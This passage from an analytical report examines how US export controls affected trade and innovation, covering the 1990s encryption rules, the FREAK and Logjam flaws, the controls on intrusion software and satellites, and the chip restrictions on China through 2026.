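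Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, but that motivated users, who may have worried the government most, could still get it. The intelligence gained from less motivated users is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harms of the controls. The National Research Council's report is the closest to an independent assessment, and the committee members with security clearances still favoured wider use of encryption.

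Ending the controls seems to have done little immediate damage to intelligence gathering. The Cipher Brief attributes this to the fact that few people used encryption, which was expensive and hard to set up and slowed computers down. The NSA also found other ways to read messages. A British document from 2010, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked, described a decade of aggressive American work on breaking internet encryption.

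The slow adoption of encryption after 2000 also casts doubt on how much the export rules had delayed it earlier. Most web traffic remained unencrypted for more than a decade after the government relaxed the rules. If they had been the main obstacle, use should have risen much faster.

Patents on public-key methods were another obstacle, which O'Reilly describes as a major barrier for two decades. The Diffie–Hellman patent expired in April 1997 and the RSA patent in September 2000. The RSA patent applied only in the United States, so American programmers faced both a patent and an export limit that many of their foreign competitors did not. The patents expired in the same years that the government loosened its rules, so the timing of later growth cannot show how much each change contributed.

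The rules probably did the most harm where companies were already building encryption into popular products. In those products, the rules determined how strong the encryption was. As Bernstein points out, they did not stop people from shopping online. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while most encrypted connections still used weak keys.

### FREAK and Logjam

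When a browser connects to a web server, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s, programmers gave servers a weak "export-grade" option so that foreign browsers could connect. Many server operators never removed it. In 2015, researchers revealed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker who controlled part of the network make modern software use the old 512-bit keys. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic.

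FREAK affected RSA keys. In March 2015, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the export-grade version. Logjam, which followed in May, affected the Diffie–Hellman method. According to Softpedia's *TLS Protocol Flawed HTTPS Connections Susceptible to FREAK Like Attack*, 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to Logjam, as were between 8.4 and 14.8 per cent of mail servers, depending on the kind.

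Many of these servers also shared the same public number (23 in the example of Ann and Bob). Most of the work of breaking a key depends only on that number, so an attacker could do it once and reuse the result. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, found that doing this work for a single 512-bit number would expose 80 per cent of the servers that still supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman.

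These figures measure how many servers were vulnerable, not actual attacks, and nobody knows whether spies or criminals had found the flaws earlier. The repair was fairly easy. By 2016 only about 1 per cent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman, according to Threatpost. Operators could have removed the option at any time after 2000, so they share the blame with the government that had required it. Equipment that is harder to update can stay vulnerable for longer. In 2023 researchers found a flaw linked to export-grade encryption in TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries.

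### Controls on intrusion software

By 2013 some governments wanted to control software that breaks into computers. European companies had sold spyware to authoritarian states, which used it against dissidents and journalists. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for such software to their common export control list.

The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a running program so that the program carried out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems, equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because a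 traveller with an infected laptop would then have been an exporter.

Security researchers objected that they do much of the same work as spyware makers. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it, and knowledge of how to do so could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The list exempted published information, so a researcher could publish a flaw without a licence but might need one to warn a foreign software maker privately so that it could fix the flaw first. Companies with security teams in several countries might also need licences for conversations between colleagues.

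In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed an American version with few exceptions, under which it would refuse most licences for products that could use previously unknown flaws. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. The department abandoned the draft that summer, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the list.

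The rules that other countries had already adopted disrupted some research. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where it had planned to pay for newly discovered flaws, because Japan's controls were so complex. Nobody has measured how common such decisions were. The controls also gave governments some power over spyware companies. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company. But licensing doesn't prevent sales that a government supports. The Israeli company NSO sold its Pegasus spyware to foreign governments with Israel's approval.

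In December 2017 the Wassenaar members narrowed the controls. They exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks, and software limited to installing updates with the owner's permission. They also replaced a broad reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software. The new term was "command and control", which describes how an attacker directs such software. The United States adopted the revised controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022, with an exception that lets companies make most ordinary cybersecurity exports without a licence.

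## 1998–2014: communications satellites treated as weapons

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites and encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible list. Encryption stayed there, but Congress returned satellites to the munitions list in 1998, after two American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. Satellites remained on it until 2014. During those years the American share of the world's satellite-making revenue fell by half and then recovered completely, so both critics and defenders of the rule can cite these figures.

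### Two failed launches and the 1998 law

The United States first let its companies launch satellites on Chinese rockets in 1988. After the Tiananmen Square killings, each launch needed a presidential waiver, according to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In January 1995 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite made by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another crashed with Intelsat 708, made by Space Systems/Loral, also an American company.

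An insurance broker wanted to know the cause of the 1996 crash before arranging cover for more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee. It included engineers from Loral, Hughes and several other Western companies, but no American officials. The committee disputed China's explanation, named two other possible causes and recommended further tests. The Pentagon later concluded that this advice had very likely led China to the true cause. Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with ballistic missiles, so Congress feared that the companies had also improved China's missiles. Loral paid a $20 million penalty in 2002 and Hughes paid $32 million in 2003, according to New Space Economy.

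The companies had broken existing rules, because a Commerce Department licence for a satellite did not cover help with the rocket. Several members of Congress nevertheless blamed the looser satellite controls. The defence authorisation act of 1998 returned all commercial satellites and related equipment to the munitions list on 15 March 1999, whoever the customer was.

### What changed for companies

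An American satellite maker now needed the State Department's approval at almost every stage of a foreign sale: to discuss technical details with the customer, to brief insurers (most of them in London), to ship the satellite to a foreign launch site and to help the operators fly it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), prepared with the Commerce Department, found that the average wait for an agreement covering technical discussions rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

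Large sales also had to go to Congress, which companies said added at least two months. Congress would not consider a sale without a signed contract, but some foreign customers refused to sign until Congress had approved the sale. Companies had to give 45 days' notice of overseas meetings that a Pentagon monitor might attend. One company complained that it had to go through the process ten times to send the same briefing about a fault to ten customers.

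The government refused only about 1 per cent of export licence applications. Nearly three-quarters of American space exports went to allied countries, but customers there faced much the same procedure as anyone else. The rule therefore hindered most sales through delay and uncertainty rather than refusal.

Suppliers had another problem, because an American part remained under American control after a foreign company built it into a satellite. Compliance costs equalled 6 to 8 per cent of foreign sales for makers of simple components, compared with about 1 per cent for companies that sold whole satellites, launches or satellite services.

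To hire a foreign engineer, a company needed an export licence and a written plan for protecting technology. It might also have to alter its building and computer network, and escort the engineer around the site. One large company told the Air Force's researchers that it had stopped hiring foreigners, although qualified Americans were scarce.

### The surveys of lost sales

For the 2007 assessment, 202 companies and business units completed a compulsory survey. They reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over 2003–06 because of munitions-list licensing. These losses equalled about 17 per cent of the foreign sales they did make, but only about 1 per cent of their total revenue, since most of their customers were American.

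The assessment also found that American companies' share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue had fallen from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. Individual orders suggest that the rule contributed. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Arabsat, a group of Arab states, chose the European company Astrium over its usual American supplier in 2003, mainly because it feared delays over export licences. Telesat of Canada also turned to Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. Chinese operators stopped buying American satellites and ordered at least six from European and Israeli companies.

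The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that satellite makers lost $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. That is about $1.9 billion a year, three times the annual loss that companies reported for 2003–06.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) was a later and much larger survey. Of its 3,780 respondents, 995 had used the export control system for space products or services. About a third of those 995 reported losing sales, worth a total of $988 million to $2 billion over 2009–12. That is $247 million to $500 million a year, less than the $588 million in the earlier survey. Most of those reporting lost sales put their loss at under $2 million, but two put theirs above $100 million. Hoffner lists the other effects that respondents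 blamed on export controls.

| Reported effect | Share of the 995 |
|---|---|
| Avoided exporting products on the munitions list | 25.7% |
| Foreign customers designed out or avoided American products | 22.5% |
| Foreign companies offered "ITAR-free" products | 19.7% |
| Changed their own research spending | 10.1% |
| Dropped or altered a line of business | 8.3% |
| Moved production or research abroad | 1.9% |

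Like most industry surveys, both relied on the judgement of companies that wanted looser rules. But satellite buyers complained too. Kent Bossart of Intelsat told Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that the rules made international contracts hard to conclude and led to lost business.

### Effects on research

Some companies said in the 2014 survey that they would not develop products they could sell to only a few customers. One abandoned a joint project with a British company because it expected the resulting product to be controlled as a munition. Among organisations that used the export control system, 28 per cent of universities had changed their research spending, compared with 9 per cent of companies. Universities depend more on foreign students and partners. One university said it could no longer launch educational payloads on foreign rockets.

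These answers do not show how much research was lost. In the 2007 survey, companies' self-funded research grew from $965 million in 2003 to $1.27 billion in 2006. The assessment suggests that smaller suppliers invested more to stay competitive.

Satellite manufacturers adapt a few basic models, called buses, for different customers. American companies had introduced no new bus since 1999, while European companies had introduced three in five years and were developing another. The export rule was not the only possible reason for the difference, because European governments helped pay for commercial satellite development.

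### "ITAR-free" satellites

In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel Space began selling a satellite that it said contained no parts covered by the American munitions rules. A customer could launch it on a Chinese rocket without American permission. Alcatel's share of the market rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line.

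Some American companies said the European Space Agency was telling European manufacturers to find suppliers outside the United States and was funding the development of replacement parts. In one case, a European manufacturer redesigned a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, to replace American components with French ones.

But the State Department discovered that the most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite, the Spacebus 4000, contained American parts. The New York company Aeroflex and other suppliers had sold them without the necessary licences. By 2013, with the American rule still in force, Thales had given up its "ITAR-free" satellites.

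Hoffner concludes that accounts of the damage exaggerate the importance of these satellites. The discovery shows that Europe had not fully replaced American components, but American companies may still have lost orders, because customers had chosen the satellites believing the label.

### How the end year changes the conclusion

Hoffner's main objection concerns the fall in market share. Studies of the rule almost always stopped at 2008 or earlier, and even the 2014 survey report repeated the old comparison with 2002–05. By 2013, with satellites still on the munitions list, the American share had reached 69 per cent. The table compares each year's share with the 63 per cent of 1996–98, using annual figures from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, including those in its *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015) and the 2016 edition.

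| End year | American share | Change in points | What a study ending there might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 40% | −23 | The rule did great harm within two years |
| 2008 | 30% | −33 | The harm kept growing |
| 2009 | 57% | −6 | The harm was small |
| 2013 | 69% | +6 | The rule did no harm |
| 2015 | 60% | −3 | The 2014 reform did not help |

Averaging several years makes the comparison depend less on any single one. Over 2009–14 the American share was 59 per cent, only four points below the starting figure. But averaging does not correct for a poor starting point, for other causes of the decline or for revenue that foreign competitors had no chance of winning, and all three problems affect this comparison.

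The association counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually two or three years after the order. Many of the orders behind the 1996–98 figures therefore came before the Commerce Department took over in 1996. Hoffner infers that the supposedly free period was mostly one of munitions control. He overstates this somewhat, because the two departments had already divided the work in the early 1990s, according to an earlier history in The Space Review. The delay also weakens the case against the rule. Customers ordered most of the satellites launched in 2001 before the rule took effect or soon afterwards, so the rule can hardly explain most of the fall to 40 per cent by that year.

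The collapse of the telecommunications boom better explains the early decline. American companies had built large groups of low-orbit satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, which both went bankrupt, and a third company, Teledesic, cancelled its plans. Foreign governments were also building their own satellite industries, as CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2008) points out.

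Hoffner's figure for 2013 also has a weakness, because total revenue includes satellites that the American government buys from American companies. These contracts made up 75 per cent of American manufacturers' revenue in 2014. If they are excluded, American companies earned about $2.5 billion of the remaining $8.4 billion, or 30 per cent, instead of the published 63 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is also imperfect, because the foreign total still includes sales to foreign manufacturers' own governments. No comparable figure exists for 1996–98, so the recovery in total revenue does not prove that exports recovered.

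Commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator, provide a better test because counting only these leaves out the low-orbit groups and military satellites. The American share of launches in this category fell from 72 per cent in 1994–98 to 62 per cent in 2002–06. American companies won 65 per cent of new orders in 2013, 57 per cent in 2014 and 65 per cent in 2015. Orders and launches are not strictly comparable, but the American share seems to have fallen by about ten points and then stayed near that level.

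Losing ten points of a market of about 20 satellites a year means losing two satellites a year. At The Space Review's prices of $200 million to $500 million each, including launch and insurance, those two would be worth $400 million to $1 billion. The $588 million in the 2007 survey falls within that range, although it also covers other products. If the rule caused the whole ten-point loss, the damage was substantial for an industry with few customers, but far smaller than the fall from 63 to 41 per cent suggests. Other causes surely contributed, so the rule's effect was probably smaller still.

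### The 2014 reform

At the end of 2012, Congress restored the President's power to take satellites off the munitions list. The Defense and State Departments had reported on the risks that April, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). In November 2014, commercial communications satellites, less powerful observation satellites and thousands of kinds of parts moved to the Commerce Department's list. Military and intelligence satellites and 16 critical technologies stayed under the State Department. Companies could send many of the transferred items to close allies without a licence, and could apply for a licence before signing a contract.

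The law required the Commerce Department to refuse exports of the transferred items to China, including American parts inside foreign satellites. A buyer that wanted to use a Chinese rocket therefore faced the same obstacle as before.

It is hard to judge the reform's effect from the early figures. American companies won 65 per cent of commercial geostationary orders in both 2013 and 2015, but there were only 17 orders in 2015, so each accounted for about six points. Later revenue figures are also hard to interpret. In 2025 American companies built 83 per cent of commercially procured satellites but earned only 47 per cent of manufacturing revenue, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026). Many of those satellites were small and cheap, and belonged to broadband networks that barely existed in 2014.

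### Was China's space programme slowed?

The rule did reduce China's launch business. Chinese rockets had made seven of the 21 launches for Iridium's first network in the late 1990s. After 1999, China could in practice compete only to launch satellites without American parts, and few existed. Its launch company lost revenue and the chance to gain more experience with foreign customers.

Any delay in the Chinese government's own programme is much harder to find. China launched its first navigation satellite in 2000 and its first astronaut in 2003. Chinese operators could still buy communications satellites from Europe and Israel. China also developed a large one of its own, the DFH-4, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. The American rule gave China a reason to build the DFH-4 and some foreign customers a reason to buy it, but the Chinese government wanted its own satellite industry anyway.

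China might have advanced faster still with American components and advice. Nobody has measured the difference, and Hoffner recommends that the government study it before changing the rules again. By the time the rule took effect, Chinese engineers had already received the advice on their rockets that prompted it.

### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

Countries may build substitutes for a technology even while they still have access to the original, as they did with satellite navigation. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS), causing errors of up to about 100 metres. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived its Soviet-era GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

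In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that the mere possibility of losing access to GPS drove both allies and rivals to build their own navigation systems. They see a close parallel with frontier AI, where a few American and Chinese companies supply models that other countries increasingly depend on. The timing of Galileo offers some support. The European Union approved its development in 2002, two years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, so it was not simply trying to escape a poor signal. But European governments also wanted the project's jobs and technical skills, and China's armed forces would have wanted an independent system however generous the American terms.

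The substitutes took a long time to build. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and BeiDou completed worldwide coverage in 2020. The United States lost no sales to them, because GPS is free to use, but it can no longer cut other countries off from satellite navigation by withholding GPS.

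## 2018–2026: chip controls and the semiconductor industries of China and the United States

China could still use GPS while it built BeiDou, but in semiconductors it has had to look for substitutes while the United States cut off its supplies. Since 2018 Washington has restricted sales to individual Chinese companies, then sales of whole classes of chips, and then sales of the machines and memory needed to make them. China now produces AI chips in large numbers, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia.

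### Four chokepoints

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with design software sold mainly by the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and a division of Germany's Siemens. In the factory, lithography machines then use light to project the pattern onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines and must expose the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects.

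TSMC of Taiwan makes most advanced processors, including Nvidia's. China's largest contract manufacturer, SMIC, is several years behind. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Most of these chokepoints are outside the United States, so Washington has needed its allies' cooperation, as it did in CoCom.

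### From single companies to whole technologies

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE, which had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its leaders.

Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, went on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still make the chips that Huawei designed, so in 2020 the department began requiring a licence from any foreign factory that used American tools to make them. That December it listed SMIC, and said it would normally refuse licences for items needed only to make chips of the 10-nanometre generation or newer. (Smaller numbers denote newer generations, but no longer measure any part of the chip.)

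The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to the whole of China. They restricted equipment for advanced chip factories and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. They also required a licence for any AI chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800:

Score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

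Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Nvidia cut the chip's data rate to 400 gigabytes a second, left the score unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate condition and added limits on the score per square millimetre, to keep buyers from getting around the controls by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits.

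| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data rate (gigabytes a second) | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licences considered case by case from January 2026 |

In December 2024 the department extended the controls to HBM and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Chinese buyers had anticipated the rule, and Epoch AI estimates that they stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before it took effect.

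### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export its H20 chip to China. The administration let sales resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, whose processing score is more than three times the 2022 limit. The formal rule followed in January and, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, required independent testing in the United States and capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Chips passing through the United States also faced a 25 per cent tariff.

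By the end of May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*), but Beijing kept most of them out. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China allowed the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

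Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. A day earlier, the Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips located in other countries.

Congress may now make the controls harder to reverse. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, one would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, another would require location tracking in those chips, and the third would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking machines.

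### What listing a customer cost American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to American companies when the Commerce Department restricted one of their Chinese customers. They matched the department's lists with a database of suppliers and customers, then compared the share prices of 156 American suppliers with prices predicted from wider market movements. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 per cent further than predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together the suppliers lost about $130 billion.

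Crosignani and colleagues estimated the effect on the businesses themselves using difference-in-differences over the three years before and after a listing. They compared these businesses with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers | +50% to +75% |
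| New relationships with Chinese customers | −60% to −68% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | −25% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Suppliers thus dropped Chinese customers they could still legally serve, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods or be added to the list. The suppliers did not find replacement customers within three years, either at home or in allied countries.

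The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, which reflects expected profits over many years, so it is not comparable to an annual loss of sales such as Finan's estimate for 1985. The estimates for revenue and jobs may be somewhat too high. They leave out 17 suppliers whose shares fell more at a later listing than at the first, though including them gave similar but less precise results.

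The study does not measure research spending. If that spending had fallen in proportion to revenue, as Finan assumed, it would have dropped 8.6 per cent. But the companies maintained their capital spending, which suggests they protected long-term investment and cut staff instead.

CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead* replies to one of the study's co-authors that lost sales matter less than whether American companies stay ahead of foreign ones. It argues that the greater danger is foreign suppliers taking those sales, which would help China reach the frontier sooner and then displace American products around the world. The listings that Crosignani and colleagues studied did not do well by this standard. The listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers barely changed. Non-American companies that already sold to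 them earned more. ASML, for example, sold lithography machines to Chinese chipmakers for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

### Why Nvidia kept growing

Nvidia has lost far more potential business in China than most of those suppliers, but it has still grown. Its licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 were $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of its total revenue. Xinhua reported that total as $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that so many other customers were waiting for chips that total revenue would not suffer (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

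While this shortage lasts, the controls mostly change who gets Nvidia's chips, and the company does not need to cut research. The suppliers in the New York study did not have other buyers waiting. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would have to do without a market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued at $50 billion.

### What SMIC and Huawei can make

After losing access to TSMC, Huawei could not sell phones with new processors of its own design until August 2023, when it released a phone whose processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre-class process without EUV machines. Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million devices with its own processors, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

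SMIC has kept improving. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a July teardown that found transistors packed more tightly than before, but much lower efficiency than in foreign chips. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest processors, and expects a roughly twofold gap to last until 2030. Huawei is trying to get round this gap by stacking layers of circuits, which it began doing in phones in 2026 but does not plan to do in AI chips until 2030.

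AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because they are larger, and one defect can ruin a whole chip. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of working chips, known as the yield, is:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of processors measuring 800 square millimetres would. SMIC does not publish its yields, but the formula may explain why Huawei redesigned its AI chip as it came to depend more on SMIC. The 2025 version has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 version has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, this change would raise the yield of each piece from 18 to 35 per cent.

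In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *美商務部談出口管制 限縮華為AI晶片產量* (2025). Epoch AI later put the number at 800,000. Foreign parts probably explain some of the difference. Huawei had used another company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in breach of the controls, and it had a large stock of South Korean memory.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The table shows where it thinks their memory will come from.

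| Type of memory | Huawei AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative, but on these estimates only 16 per cent of the chips would contain Chinese HBM. Together the 1.5 million chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's output for 2026 would equal 23 million H100s. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028, even though Chinese memory production is growing quickly.

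Others think SMIC's manufacturing capacity is the tighter limit. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) argued that capacity was a more immediate problem than chip design. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times what Huawei would need to make millions of processors a month. Which limit matters more depends largely on how many of those wafers go to phones and to Huawei's competitors.

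### A protected market

The shortage has made Chinese chips expensive and Chinese chipmaking profitable. CNews reported in September 2026 that makers of AI chips had raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, mainly because memory had become more expensive worldwide. Huawei's best AI chip now lists at over 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 but on paper does more than six times as many calculations per dollar. SMIC's third-quarter profit more than doubled from a year earlier, and Chinese customers provided 91 per cent of its record revenue of $3.19 billion (Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

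Napoleon's blockade similarly helped French spinners by making a stronger rival's goods scarce. But French spinners could get the machines they needed, whereas SMIC cannot buy the best ones. Chinese companies have replaced some foreign equipment. Naura makes machines for etching silicon and depositing thin layers on it, and Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. Shanghai Micro Electronics says chipmakers have used its lithography machines to produce more than 10 million wafers. But the model it displayed in November is a "dry" machine, a simpler type than the immersion machines SMIC uses for its most advanced chips. Even a Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* named the most advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck. Epoch AI doubts that China will make EUV machines before 2030.

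Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that a total ban on chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in January that China would do this anyway and American chips would only help it in the meantime (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

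China's handling of the H200 supports Amodei's argument. When the United States allowed sales of the chip, the Chinese government kept its market largely closed, so Huawei remained protected from competition. China had also set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, before any of these controls. But the cutoffs of ZTE and Huawei probably made self-sufficiency more urgent, and without them the Chinese government might have let in more American chips.

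### Did controlled Chinese firms do more research?

The most careful evidence comes from an older and milder American rule. In 2007 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported products only in the 18 removed.

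The controls cut the affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent and from the whole world by 55.4 per cent. Relative to the comparison group, the firms' research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. They patented more in both the restricted technologies and unrelated fields. Their Chinese suppliers concentrated on the restricted goods and filed more than four times as many patent applications related to those goods. The response came mostly from firms not owned by the state.

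Officials considered military usefulness, American exports and foreign availability when they chose the 18 excluded products, so firms that imported the other products may have worked in faster-moving fields. Liu and colleagues checked this by matching similar firms and by allowing for earlier growth and patenting, and the results held. But more patents do not necessarily mean the firms replaced the goods they had lost. If they had replaced them cheaply, they would have needed to spend less on research.

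*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* covers more recent restrictions and finds no comparable surge. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, relative to other fields. Chinese applications abroad also fell, but those at home did not fall significantly, so the drop abroad does not necessarily mean that Chinese firms did less research.

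Liu and colleagues followed firms that had lost a particular input, whereas the later study counted all applications in a field, including those from firms that had never bought American goods. A strong response from a few firms might not show up in that total.

The 2007 result may not carry over to today's chip controls. Patents show effort, and SMIC's engineers have clearly worked hard, but cutting off EUV machines can still slow Chinese innovation because nobody can quickly invent a substitute. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) suggests that cutting off American science, by contrast, may do little to slow Chinese inventions if they rest mainly on Chinese science.

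### China's rare-earth controls

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. In 2010, when it mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply, China cut its export quotas by about 40 per cent, and prices soared. A study by Alfaro and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that the cuts led to new supplies elsewhere and to more innovation worldwide in industries that use a lot of rare earths, a case of induced substitution that worked against China.

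New suppliers only partly replaced China's rare earths. By 2024 China's share of mining had fallen to about 70 per cent, but it still did about 90 per cent of the refining. Some of the new producers also failed when prices collapsed. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015, the year China abolished its quotas. A country that relaxes a control can thus undercut the competitors that the control created, if their governments let its goods back in. Huang's case for selling chips to China depends on the same effect, but Beijing has largely blocked it by limiting the H200.

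In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks some foreign car factories had to stop production. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal that eased rare-earth exports. China announced wider controls in October, then in November suspended them for a year.

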